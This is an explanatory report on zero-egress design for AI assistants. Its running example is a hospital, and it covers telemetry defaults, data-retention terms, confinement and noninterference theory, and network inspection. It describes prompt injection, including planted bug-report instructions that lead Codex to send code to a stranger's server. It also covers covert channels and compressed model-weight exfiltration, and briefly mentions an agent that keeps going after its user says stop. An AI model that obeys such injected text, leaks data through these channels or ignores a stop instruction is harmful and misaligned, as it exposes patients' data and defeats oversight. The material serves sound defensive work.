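# Zero-egress design for AI systems: limiting outbound calls to hosted models, telemetry endpoints and plugins

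## Outbound calls and the meaning of zero egress

An AI system usually depends on computers its owner does not control. The language model, the part that reads and writes text, often runs in another company's data centre. The application around the model reports errors to a second company, searches the web through a third and installs code from public libraries. Each is an *outbound call*, a connection that starts inside a boundary, reaches a service outside it and brings back a reply. *Egress* is the data that leaves the boundary. Zero-egress design means building systems that make no outbound calls, though people often also use the term for systems that make a few and control them closely.

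Long before language models, network engineers filtered outgoing traffic at the edge of company networks, and military and industrial operators kept some computers off outside networks entirely, an arrangement called an air gap. Language models increase the risk of outbound calls because the text sent to a model is often the confidential material itself, and the text that comes back can change what the software does next.

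### One question, four dependencies

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital gives 500 staff an assistant that answers questions using patient records. It processes 40 million tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, or about 80,000 per staff member, which could be ten questions at 8,000 tokens each. The assistant calls four outside services. The first is a hosted model, which another company runs and the hospital reaches over the network. The second is an analytics service that collects telemetry, meaning data on usage, errors and performance. The third is a web-search plugin, an added tool that lets the model fetch public pages. The fourth is a registry that supplies software packages and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

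Commercial products have much the same design. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a hosted model that draws on patient records from Epic, a widely used record system, and on a plugin for nine public sources such as PubMed. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that Scout, a record assistant at Duke University's health system, used a median of 9.18 billion tokens a week in the month after it opened to the whole system. That is more than thirty times the invented hospital's use. Scout averages over a million tokens a task, so the hospital's 40 million tokens would cover only about 34 such tasks. Its assistant therefore has to send short excerpts, so the amount of the record sent with each question is a design choice, separate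 from any firewall.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, is still right given the latest kidney results.

1. The doctor's browser sends the question to the application server, which stands inside the hospital. Nothing has left yet.
2. The server searches the record and picks out the medication list, two creatinine results (a measure of kidney function), the patient's age and weight, and the last clinic letter. It joins these to the question and to some standing instructions. The result is the prompt.
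3. The server knows the model provider's name but needs a numerical address. It gets one from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory.
4. The server opens an encrypted connection to that address and sends the prompt. The reply is a request to run a search, with a query such as "apixaban dose age 84 creatinine 1.6".
5. The search plugin makes its own lookup and its own call, and returns passages from public web pages.
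6. The server sends a second prompt, which repeats the first and adds the search results. This time the reply is an answer, and the doctor reads it.
7. In the background, the application sends the analytics service a record of the event.

The assistant called the registry when the hospital installed or updated the software, and does not use it to answer. A model connected to tools in this way and run in a loop, so that its text becomes actions, is called an *agent*.

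The name lookup is also egress, though it is easy to forget. If the hospital's own DNS server has no stored answer, it passes the name outward until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, and whoever runs that server can read the name. A program could therefore send data out by hiding it in the name, without opening a connection to a website. Security specialists call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that has another purpose.

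The request that follows has an address, a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit it), a key that identifies the customer and usually a body of text. A GET request can carry data in its address, so a rule that permits only fetching does not stop data from leaving. Encryption hides the contents from the networks along the way, but the service that receives the request can read them. The reply comes back over the connection that the hospital opened, so a firewall that refuses all incoming connections still lets it through.

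| Dependency | When the assistant calls it | What leaves | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Every question, often more than once | Question, record excerpts, instructions, earlier search results | Answer text, or a request to run a tool |
| Analytics service | During and after every question | Timings, errors, user and device identifiers; with some settings, whole prompts and tool results | An acknowledgement; with some products, settings that switch features on or off |
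| Web-search plugin | When the model's output requests a search | Query words, which may come from the record | Passages and links that strangers wrote |
| Package and weight registry | At installation and update, sometimes at start-up | Names and versions of packages and models | Code that runs inside the hospital, and model weights |

The data in the analytics row can be as sensitive as the data in the model row. OpenAI's account of how it runs its coding agent Codex lists user prompts, tool results and use of Model Context Protocol servers (plugins that follow a common standard) among the events Codex can export as telemetry. The sample configuration sends these events to a collector on the same machine, so telemetry need not leave it.

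Web search also sends data out. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant reduces the prompt to a query of a few words and removes user and tenant identifiers before sending the query to Bing. This protects the identity of the person asking, but the query's contents still leave the organization. In a hospital, an age, a drug and a laboratory value may be sensitive enough to make that a problem.

A real system will probably have more than four dependencies. The engineering blog tianpan.co mentions hosted services that index documents for search, hosted models that grade other models' answers, and scripts that run when a package installs. It suggests running the whole system on a network that blocks every outbound connection and noting what breaks. The blog says most teams find five to fifteen dependencies they had not known about. It gives no data for this, but the test is cheap and any hospital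 could run it.

### Three degrees of restriction

With *filtered egress*, programs make their own outside connections and a firewall blocks those that break its rules. The usual rule is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and the firewall blocks all others. The hospital's allowlist has four entries. However, an allowlist restricts only the first destination. A permitted search service will fetch pages from almost anywhere, so the assistant's *transitive reach*, everything it can reach through permitted services, includes most of the public web.

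With *egress through a single proxy*, programs can connect directly only to the egress proxy, which looks up names, makes outside connections for them and keeps a log. The hospital could set the proxy to refuse any telemetry message that contains a patient number. To read the contents, however, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, so the hospital must install its own certificate on every machine involved. Without decryption, the log holds little more than destinations, times and volumes.

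*Zero egress by construction* means that the system has no route to the outside, so keeping data in doesn't depend on settings or promises. The hospital would run an open-weight model (one whose parameters it can download) on its own hardware, keep telemetry on a local server, and give up live web search. Packages would come from an offline mirror, an internal copy that staff fill by controlled transfer and that never downloads them on request.

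*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, in operation since September 2026. The model runs on one server inside the hospital's closed network. The team removed web search from the application, bundled the packages that staff commonly need, and did not use the browser's speech recognition because it would have sent patients' voices to a cloud service.

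A setting that blocks outbound calls can look like a design that makes them impossible. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two settings for Codex in the cloud. Off blocks the internet completely, and on allows access, with an optional allowlist of domains and request methods. On a user's own computer, according to OpenAI's configuration guide, commands run by default in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with network access off. One line in a configuration file turns it on, and another option limits the traffic to what a proxy's rules allow. Off is a sensible default, but if one line can turn access on, somebody has to keep checking that nobody has added it.

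### Contractual promises

A hospital that keeps the hosted model can ask the provider to promise how it will treat data once the hospital has sent it. The best-known promise is zero data retention. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep prompts or replies from approved customers after it has processed the request.

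The provider's promise to delete data is a different kind of protection from the three degrees of restriction. It applies only after the record excerpts have left the hospital, and the hospital cannot check from its own side that the provider deletes them. The promise also does not affect what the provider sends back.

The arrangement also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw particular models from the arrangement for particular customers with written notice. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged content for up to two years and excludes third-party tools from the arrangement. Those tools would include the hospital's search plugin and analytics service.

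Providers' retention terms can also change. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a rule in force from 9 June 2026 had the company keep prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. The rule was meant to help detect attacks that show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variants of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Customers objected, and according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic then let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention while it prepared a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. In early December the 30-day rule was still the standard term for these models, and the new system was the main way around it. OpenAI is testing a similar compromise,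 in which automated checks examine related requests together and send company staff a warning without the text. Both schemes limit who can read the data, but the prompt still goes to the provider.

The hospital also needs to know whether its legal agreements cover each tool. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires it to have a contract called a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient information on its behalf. OpenAI's agreement excludes live web search but can cover searches of stored pages. However, an older preview version of the search tool ignores the setting that restricts it to stored pages and searches the live web. Anthropic warns that a successful request doesn't prove that its agreement covers that request.

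Contracts still give the hospital legal remedies and set duties, which a firewall cannot do. But they are evidence only of what a company has promised to do with data, and a claim of zero egress needs evidence that the data never reached the company.

### Which boundary?

"Zero egress" has no meaning until someone names the boundary. The boundary might run around a process (one running program), a machine, an organisation's network or a cloud tenancy (the machines and services in a customer's own account with a cloud provider). If the hospital replaces the hosted model with an open-weight one on a separate server and removes the other outside services, it could run the system in its own machine room or on rented machines in its cloud account. It might also restore live web search later.

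| Does patient data cross this boundary? | Machine room | Rented cloud machines | Rented machines with live web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Application server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's own network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's network and cloud tenancy together | No | No | Yes, if query words come from the record |

Even the strictest of these fails at the first two boundaries, because the application has to send the prompt to the model server. This is harmless if the hospital cares about its network as a whole, but it matters a lot if the hospital distrusts the application and wants to confine it.

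A Microsoft product provides a real example of the last column. Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* states that the search tool works in a "network-secured" project on the company's AI platform but behaves like a public endpoint, and that the data flows outside the compliance and geographic boundary of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An administrator who saw only the project's label could easily miss this.

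A zero-egress label can also cover only one kind of traffic. In NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime routes all agent inference to a local GPU*, "zero cloud egress" describes calls to the model. The software routes these calls to a local server and blocks outside model providers. An agent could meet that description and still send telemetry or fetch packages.

Services with similar names can have different data boundaries. Amazon holds the retained data of customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic holds it for those who use Claude Platform on AWS, which is also on Amazon's cloud. Duke's security reviewers asked whether protected information could leave Duke, and Yeh and colleagues price Scout's model use at Azure OpenAI rates. This suggests, though the paper does not say so explicitly, that "Duke" in the reviewers' question includes a cloud tenancy as well as the health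 system's own machines. Other hospitals set the boundary at their own network. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an on-premises assistant that 1,028 people used over five months at a European university hospital.

A testable zero-egress claim specifies both the boundary and the traffic it covers. For example, a hospital could claim that no patient text leaves its network by any path, including telemetry and DNS lookups.

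### Three aims

People restrict outbound calls for three reasons, and a measure that serves one may do little for the others.

The most familiar purpose is to keep data inside the system. This includes preventing both exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system) and the routine disclosures in the first table, which happen without an attacker.

Another aim is to keep hostile input out. Software from a registry may contain malicious code, and a web page may contain a *prompt injection*, text that a model follows as if its user had written it. OpenAI noted in its safety document for an earlier version of Codex that network access and web search increase exposure to hostile input, because the model then reads text from websites, documentation and search results as well as the user's files. Hostile input can also cause data to leak. In an example from OpenAI's guide to internet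 access, instructions planted in a bug report lead Codex to send the user's latest code change to a stranger's server.

The last purpose is to limit what a misbehaving agent can reach. An agent can misbehave without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement on data retention gives the example of an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop.

A control can keep harmful content out without keeping data in, or the reverse. If the hospital permits calls only to the hosted model, record excerpts still leave all day, but the system cannot pick up instructions planted in web pages. An offline mirror ends calls to the registry, but a malicious package that staff copy into it is as dangerous as before.

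The Hokkaido system also relies on a closed network to keep data in, while file permissions do much to contain the agent. Enda and colleagues isolate the sandbox where the agent runs code, so that it can reach the internet or the hospital network only through interfaces the team prepared in advance. They accept that the model may still follow instructions planted in an attachment, but the damage would be limited to the user's own conversation and workspace, plus any shared folders the user has permission to write to.

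In the case of the doctor asking about apixaban, the hostile text could be in a scanned letter from another clinic. A closed network would keep the record from being sent out, but the text could still cause a wrong answer about the dose and, if the assistant had permission to edit the record, a wrong entry.

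## Theory: what isolation can guarantee

A closed network keeps a patient's record inside only if it blocks every path out, including those that do not look like network connections. Computer scientists began studying this problem in the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer and ran programs written by others.

### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. The service can harm the customer by working badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Wrong outputs are evidence of bad work, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The note lists seven ways to leak data, and each has a rough counterpart in the hospital's assistant.

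| How the service leaks | Rough counterpart in the hospital |
|---|---|
| It remembers the data until its owner next calls it | A model provider keeps prompts in its logs |
| It writes to a permanent file that its owner can read | The assistant saves a letter in a shared cloud folder |
| It makes a temporary file and lets its owner look before the file disappears | The assistant creates a short-lived download link |
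| It sends a message to a program its owner controls | The application sends telemetry |
| It encodes data in the bill | The number of tokens on the provider's invoice varies with the data |
| It locks and unlocks files while another program checks them | Two programs on one server share a file or a queue |
| It varies its use of the processor and disk, which changes the speed of other programs | Another customer's program runs on the same rented machine |

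The file-lock leak requires only permission to read files. The operating system stops one program from writing a file while another reads it, so a locked file can stand for 1 and an unlocked file for 0. The service locks or unlocks one file to set the bit, then locks a second to signal that the bit is ready. The receiving program tests the first file and locks a third to confirm. Both then release their signals and move on to the next bit. The last leak in the table is noisier because other programs also affect the machine's speed. A suitable code still gets the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has some effect on that speed.

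Lampson then set out conditions for stopping the leaks. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next. If it meets that condition, *total isolation*, meaning no calls to any other program, is enough to confine it. This is impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak. A weaker rule, *transitivity*, lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. For bills and machine load, *masking* requires the customer to decide in advance what will appear in them, much as a buyer states the price in a purchase order and the seller can refuse the job. The operating system then holds the program to these figures, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. A customer who finds this too expensive can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

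Transitivity makes a hosted model awkward. The assistant calls the model, but the hospital can't confine another company's data centre, so it has to trust the provider and its contract. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, it can confine the assistant and the model together.

Lampson argued from examples and offered no proof. He conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also did not guarantee usefulness, since a confined program cannot leak but may stop working.

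### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the list of leaks with a single test. They treat a system as a machine that is always in some state. Users issue commands, which may change the state, and each user sees some output. Now take any history of commands, *w*, and delete every command that came from a group of users *G*. If the users in another group see exactly the same output with and without the deleted commands, and this is true of every possible history, then *G* does not interfere with them. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

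output(*w*, *u*) = output(purge*_G_*(*w*), *u*) for every history *w* and every user *u* in the other group,

where purge*_G_*(*w*) is the history with *G*'s commands removed.

For the hospital, *G* is everyone and everything inside the boundary, and *u* is anybody outside. Suppose a doctor asks about apixaban, a stranger opens the hospital's public website, and the assistant searches the record. The purged history contains only the stranger's visit. The stranger must see the same page under the full history and the purged one.

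| System | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model server with no link to the outside | Yes | Nothing that outsiders see depends on it |
| Server that sends an identical status message every minute, whatever happens inside | Yes | Data leaves, but the message would be the same without any inside activity |
| Assistant that sends encrypted prompts to a hosted model | No | The provider reads the prompt, and a network operator can see that someone asked something |
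| Assistant that looks up a domain name only when a doctor asks a question | No | The lookup disappears when the question does |
| Assistant on the same machine as the public website | Only if its load never changes what visitors see, including delays | Response time is an output if visitors can measure it |

The test is whether anything people inside do changes what outsiders see. A system can therefore pass while sending data, if the data doesn't depend on activity inside, and can fail by sending a single empty request, if that activity affects whether or when the request is sent. The test covers only one direction, so a hospital that wants isolation both ways needs a second condition, that nothing outsiders do changes what people inside see.

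Nobody can check every history one by one. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of Goguen and Meseguer's theorem that reduces the job to single steps. Suppose we can say when two states "look the same" to an outsider. The system passes if three things are true:

1. States that look the same give the outsider the same output.
2. States that look the same still do after the same action in both.
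3. An inside action never changes how the state looks to the outsider.

The proof starts with short histories and extends them one action at a time. An engineer can therefore prove isolation for a small, well-specified component, but the proof applies to the running software only if the software matches the specification.

The test is too strict for an egress proxy, which exists to let some inside activity affect the outside. Deleting that activity changes what outsiders see. Rushby discusses the same difficulty in an encryption device, where messages must pass from the secret side to the public side, but only through the encryption unit or a controlled bypass for addresses. The fix, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete only those inside actions that have no permitted chain of later actions leading through the intermediary to the outsider. A system that passes the revised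 test sends everything through the proxy, but passing doesn't show whether the proxy removes the patient's details.

Goguen and Meseguer count as output only what the system itself gives to users, so a proof of noninterference does not cover heat or radio signals from the machine unless somebody has added them to the model. They also exclude inference, as when someone works out a forbidden fact from several permitted ones.

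### Two rules for one call

Military computer projects of the same period used simpler rules based on labels. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled computers that hold data at several levels of classification, and defined a compromise as access by someone who lacks the clearance or the need to know. The secrecy rule named after them lets a program read only data at or below its own secrecy level, so a program at a lower level can't open a secret file. It also lets a program write only at or above its own level, so a program that has read a secret can't copy it somewhere less secret. Rushby proved that systems that follow both parts of the rule satisfy noninterference, provided that "read" and "write" cover every way data moves.

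*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed the rule to protect data from corruption. It gives each program and piece of data an integrity level, a measure of how far others can rely on it.

| | A program may read data if | A program may write data if |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rule | secrecy(data) ≤ secrecy(program) | secrecy(program) ≤ secrecy(data) |
| Integrity rule | integrity(program) ≤ integrity(data) | integrity(data) ≤ integrity(program) |

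Under the integrity rule, information can never move to a higher integrity level. If a program reads one file and writes another, the second file's level can be no higher than the program's, which can be no higher than the first file's. The same limit applies at each further step, so information from a web page that strangers wrote can't reach the drug chart, however many intermediaries it passes through.

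Now suppose the assistant calls a public search service. The assistant's level is high on both scales, because it handles patient records and doctors rely on it, while the search service's level is low on both.

| | Request: the assistant writes to the service | Reply: the assistant reads from the service |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rule | Breaks it: a secret could move down | Keeps to it |
| Integrity rule | Keeps to it | Breaks it: unreliable text could move up |

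An outbound request can leak patient details, and the reply can carry injected instructions. Removing the details from the request addresses only the first problem, so the reply needs separate screening. One-way transfer equipment, which carries data in a single direction, can block either outgoing or incoming data, but not both at once.

Confidentiality and integrity need separate labels, because applying both rules to a single label blocks all information flow between different levels (Ray, 2018). Separate labels also describe the hospital's material better. For example, a published drug guide isn't secret but should be very reliable. A scanned letter from another clinic is confidential, but nobody in the hospital has checked it for planted instructions.

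*Integrity*, a set of Purdue University course slides, notes that a program has to read a secret before it can leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading any. The hospital can therefore protect a record from a program by withholding it. Cutting off outside text gives no similar assurance that the program's answers are right, because a language model can get a dose wrong even without an attacker.

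Biba also described two looser integrity policies, and both fit AI agents well. In the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least reliable thing it has read. After reading a web page, the assistant could still answer the doctor, but it could no longer edit the record. Biba disliked this policy in practice because the level never rises again unless someone restarts the program. Restarting an agent with an empty context is easy, but any notes it saved for itself would have to keep the low level.

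Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything without losing its permission to write, but it must check for itself whether what it read is sound. An agent that browses the web and can still edit records works under this policy, so its safety depends on how well the model resists injected instructions.

### Transitive reach as a graph

The rules above apply to single steps. To work out the assistant's transitive reach, draw an arrow from one service to another whenever the first can get data of its choosing delivered to the second. The original hospital design looks like this:

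```
assistant → hosted model
assistant → analytics service
assistant → package registry
assistant → search plugin → public web
```

To compute the transitive closure, we start with a set that contains only the assistant. In each round, we add everything that an arrow reaches from the current set, and we stop when a round adds nothing. Round one adds the four services on the allowlist, and round two adds the public web.

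In the sealed design, the assistant has arrows to a model server, a record database, a telemetry server and an offline mirror. None of these has an arrow to anything new, so the calculation stops after round one and the reachable set doesn't include the internet. Then, to avoid copying packages by hand, a technician lets the mirror fetch missing ones from the public registry.

```
assistant → model server
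assistant → record database
assistant → telemetry server
assistant → mirror → internet
```

If the mirror will fetch from any address a program gives it, this one arrow makes the whole internet reachable again in round two. The same fault has occurred in an AI laboratory's supposedly isolated test environment. An auditor who checked only the assistant's own firewall rules and direct connections would find nothing wrong, because the rules haven't changed and the connections all still end inside the hospital.

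The risk of an unnoticed outside link grows with the number of internal services. If each of 20 services independently has a 2% chance of having one, the chance that at least one service does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 100 services it is about 87%. The 2% is invented to illustrate why a large "internal" network is a weak boundary.

Goguen and Meseguer objected to closures of this kind because they produce many flows that can't actually occur but that somebody must still analyse. For example, the telemetry server might accept only numbers and forward nothing. A path in the graph is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a leak. If the graph is complete and has no path between two points, data can't flow between them, which is what a zero-egress claim needs. However, it is hard to be sure that no arrow is missing from the graph.

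### How much a permitted channel carries

Suppose the hospital replaces open search with 1,024 fixed web pages, and the proxy refuses any request that doesn't exactly match one of them. The assistant can no longer put patient text into a request, but it can still choose which page to ask for. A free choice among *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits, so each choice here carries 10 bits.

A malicious program could send data to someone who can read the website's logs by requesting pages that have each been assigned a number in advance. Each request would carry 10 bits, so a 128-bit encryption key would take 13 requests and a seven-digit patient number, at about 23 bits, would take three. If the program can also choose the second within each minute at which it sends a request, each request carries another 5.9 bits, and the key takes nine requests.

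These requests would be hard to notice among the 5,000 or so questions the hospital's staff ask each day. At one page per question, the channel can carry 50,000 bits a day, enough for 390 keys. Cutting the list from 1,024 pages to 32 only halves the capacity of each request, to 5 bits, so sending the key would still take only 26 requests.

To reduce the capacity to zero, the hospital has to make the requests independent of anything that happens inside. It could copy all 1,024 pages every night, at a fixed time, and let the assistant read the copies. The website would then receive the same requests whatever the doctors had asked. This is a form of masking, and it also satisfies noninterference in the outward direction, although the pages could still contain hostile text.

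### Large secrets and small ones

An easier control is to cap the volume of outgoing data. Suppose a company stores a model with 465 GB of weights on a server limited to 1 GB of outgoing data a day. A thief who could use the entire allowance would need 465 days to extract the weights. At the same average rate, a 128-bit key (16 bytes) would take about 1.4 milliseconds. Making the key take 465 days would require a limit of roughly one bit every three and a half days, which is too low for any useful service. Rate limits can protect large secrets, but they offer almost no protection for keys, passwords or a single patient's record.

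Even the 465 days may be optimistic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider a thief who has broken into a model server and hides pieces of the weights in replies to accounts the thief controls. They estimate the number of days as

*T* = *M* × *c* / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the model's size, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the daily output per account, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of the output that can hide data. If the defender has a probability *p* of noticing on any day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

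A thief can compress a model much more harshly than a company that needs it to keep running quickly for everyday use, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues report compression of 16 to 100 times with small losses. The table applies their range to the 465 GB model, assuming a 1% chance of detection each day.

| Compression | Days needed at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing undetected |
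|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 0.9% |
| 16 times | 29 | 75% |
| 100 times | 4.7 | 95% |

Brown and colleagues experimented on small models. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. It lost 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper reports 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from the error in the compressed weights. A company that sets its cap by the full size of the model should therefore plan for a thief who needs to move only a tenth of that or less.

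A defender can also limit how much data can be hidden in a model's replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A model picks each word with the help of pseudorandom numbers, so a second, trusted server that knows the starting number can rerun the calculation and check whether an honest model would have produced the same reply. Small differences in computer arithmetic leave a few legitimate alternatives, and a thief avoiding detection can hide data only in the choice among them. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the method cut the share of output that could carry stolen data to under 0.5%, which slows theft at least 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another,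 and the difference affects how many false alarms a defender would have to investigate.

Hundredfold compression would cancel most of that gain, leaving the thief only about twice as slow as before. The method also leaves small secrets exposed, since 0.5% of 1 GB is 5 MB, enough for more than 300,000 keys a day. And it checks only that the model produced the reply, so a reply passes even if a prompt injection caused the model to include a patient's number.

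### What remains with no network

An air gap removes network connections, but a useful system still produces output that people read. A doctor can repeat an answer on the phone or photograph the screen. Goguen and Meseguer allow for manual components, so the hospital can count the doctor as part of the system, but then its claim depends on what the doctor does. Restricting the form of the answers reduces what a malicious program can hide in them. If the assistant may only pick one of eight doses, each answer carries at most three bits, but the assistant is also much less helpful.

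Removable media can carry data into and out of an isolated system. The Stuxnet malware reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a USB drive. ProjectSauron, which researchers discovered in 2016 after about five years of activity, used hidden partitions on USB drives to carry data out of isolated computers. Updates create a similar problem for integrity. Without them, known flaws stay unfixed, but each update brings outside code or model weights into the most trusted part of the system, and somebody has to approve them for the higher integrity label.

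Finally, computers give off radio waves, heat and sound. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have used many of these emissions as covert channels. In *AirHopper* (2014), malware made a computer's display hardware emit FM radio signals, which a phone one to seven metres away picked up at 13 to 60 bytes a second. A 128-bit key would take about a second to send this way, but 465 GB of weights would take some 250 years at the top speed. In *BitWhisper* (2015), two computers within 40 centimetres of each other communicated through heat at one to eight bits an hour, so the same key would take between 16 hours and five days.

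Both experiments need malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. For most hospitals, controlling what staff plug in and install is probably a better use of money than shielding the room, because it also blocks the way such malware would get in.

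## Inspections: what AI software sends by default

The hospital needs a list of the connections its software tries to make so that it can draw a graph of everything its assistant can reach. The documentation lists some of them, and the source code shows more. To find the rest, someone has to run the software and monitor its network traffic.

### How to inspect a system

A full inspection goes further than blocking all traffic to see what breaks. It also logs every attempt and compares the log with the documentation. For the hospital, this could take five steps:

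1. Install the system on a test machine with invented patient records, behind a firewall that refuses and logs every outbound connection, including DNS lookups.
2. Start it, ask it questions, cause some errors, restart it, upgrade it and leave it idle for a few days. Each stage can trigger different calls.
3. For every attempt, record the time, the program and the destination.
4. Look for mismatches. A connection missing from the documentation needs an explanation. A documented connection missing from the log may depend on a condition that the test never created.
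5. Repeat the test with a stand-in server that accepts the connections and sends back plausible replies.

The last step is necessary because refusing a connection changes what software does next. A program that fails to log in never reaches the upload that would have followed, and another may try a route it would not otherwise use. A stand-in server can also reveal what the software sends, if the software accepts the server's certificate.

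A firewall can't identify which program on a computer opened an encrypted connection. The service is also hard to identify, because the connection often goes to a delivery network that many unrelated services share. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a tool that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. The tool runs on the computer itself and looks up the service's name in the machine's record of recent DNS lookups. For services on shared networks, it must do this within one to five minutes, before the entry expires.

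They also tested two simple rules that used only a program's behaviour, not which service it contacted. The rules flagged every "behavioural twin", meaning the same program contacting a service unrelated to AI. The test used only 12 artificial agents on one workstation, but the results support logging DNS names and program names together as connections happen.

### Usage statistics and their switches

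The table lists the defaults that the makers of seven common components had documented by early 2026. Later releases may differ, so the hospital should check the version it installs.

| Component | What it sends by default, and when | Recipient | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, a server that runs models for other programs | Hardware, model type and settings at start-up, then regular updates | The vLLM project | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` |
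| Hugging Face libraries, which download and load models | Library versions and features in use, during downloads and other calls | Hugging Face | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` |
| Gradio, a toolkit for web interfaces | Usage events, such as the launch of an application | Hugging Face, its owner | `GRADIO_ANALYTICS_ENABLED=False` |
| Chroma, a database for searching documents by meaning | Types of operation and numbers of items, during use | PostHog, an analytics company | `anonymized_telemetry=False` |
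| Ollama, which runs models on a personal computer | Update checks by the Mac and Windows applications; no prompts to local models | Ollama | Block the connection, or use the Linux version, which does not update itself |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Usage measurements and error reports, besides the prompts and code that go to the model | Anthropic and its contractors | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1` |
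| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Usage and health measurements and an update check, besides the prompts and code that go to the model | OpenAI | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]`, and a separate setting for update checks |

Six of the seven programs send usage data unless someone turns it off, and Ollama's desktop applications still check for updates. The usage data is mostly technical, and none of the programs is documented as including prompts in its routine statistics. But Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including any code in it. A doctor or programmer reporting a fault could easily send a patient's details that way.

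The switches are easy to miss because each component has its own. A chat page might use Gradio for the interface, vLLM for the model and a Hugging Face library to load the weights. Setting `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` covers vLLM and the Hugging Face library but not necessarily anything else. A variable set in a terminal also has no effect on a service that the operating system starts separately. According to tianpan.co, teams have to repeat this work whenever they upgrade a dependency. The site recommends an automatic check that blocks a new version if it adds an outside connection.

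Removing telemetry is more reliable than switching it off, because no later change of settings can bring it back. But removing it requires the source code. The hospital could delete the reporting code from vLLM or Codex and build its own copy, but it would have to do this again for each release. Claude Code is proprietary, so the realistic choices are its telemetry switches and a firewall. The incident reports cover the harm that analytics services have caused.

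### Connections that nobody calls telemetry

Turning off all the statistics would still leave several kinds of outbound call. The most common is probably the model download at start-up. The sample code on the page for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, identifies the model by name. When an engineer runs this code, the Hugging Face library looks up the name on Hugging Face's public site and downloads the weights and the processor, which turns text and images into the model's input. The sample question also includes the web address of a picture, which the software fetches when it processes the question.

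A model can still cause outbound calls after it has been downloaded. By default, the Hugging Face library checks for a newer version of a file even if it already has a copy. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops this and makes the library use only local files. Other libraries have to be handled separately. For example, OpenAI's tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, downloads its vocabulary on first use, so even a program that only counts tokens can make an outbound call.

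Some models come with their own code. The Hugging Face Transformers library doesn't run it unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, but the instructions for some models call for this setting. The library then runs whatever Python files are in the model's repository. If the hospital doesn't fix the exact version, those files can change between restarts. The danger is in the downloaded code, since the outgoing request contains almost nothing confidential.

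Licence checks vary by product. NVIDIA's software for dividing a graphics processor among several virtual machines runs on a licence leased from a server, and the lease has to be renewed. The company offers a licence server in its own cloud and one that customers run themselves, and only the second suits a closed network. The hospital should find out how a product checks its licence before buying it, since a licence may expire weeks after the inspection has ended.

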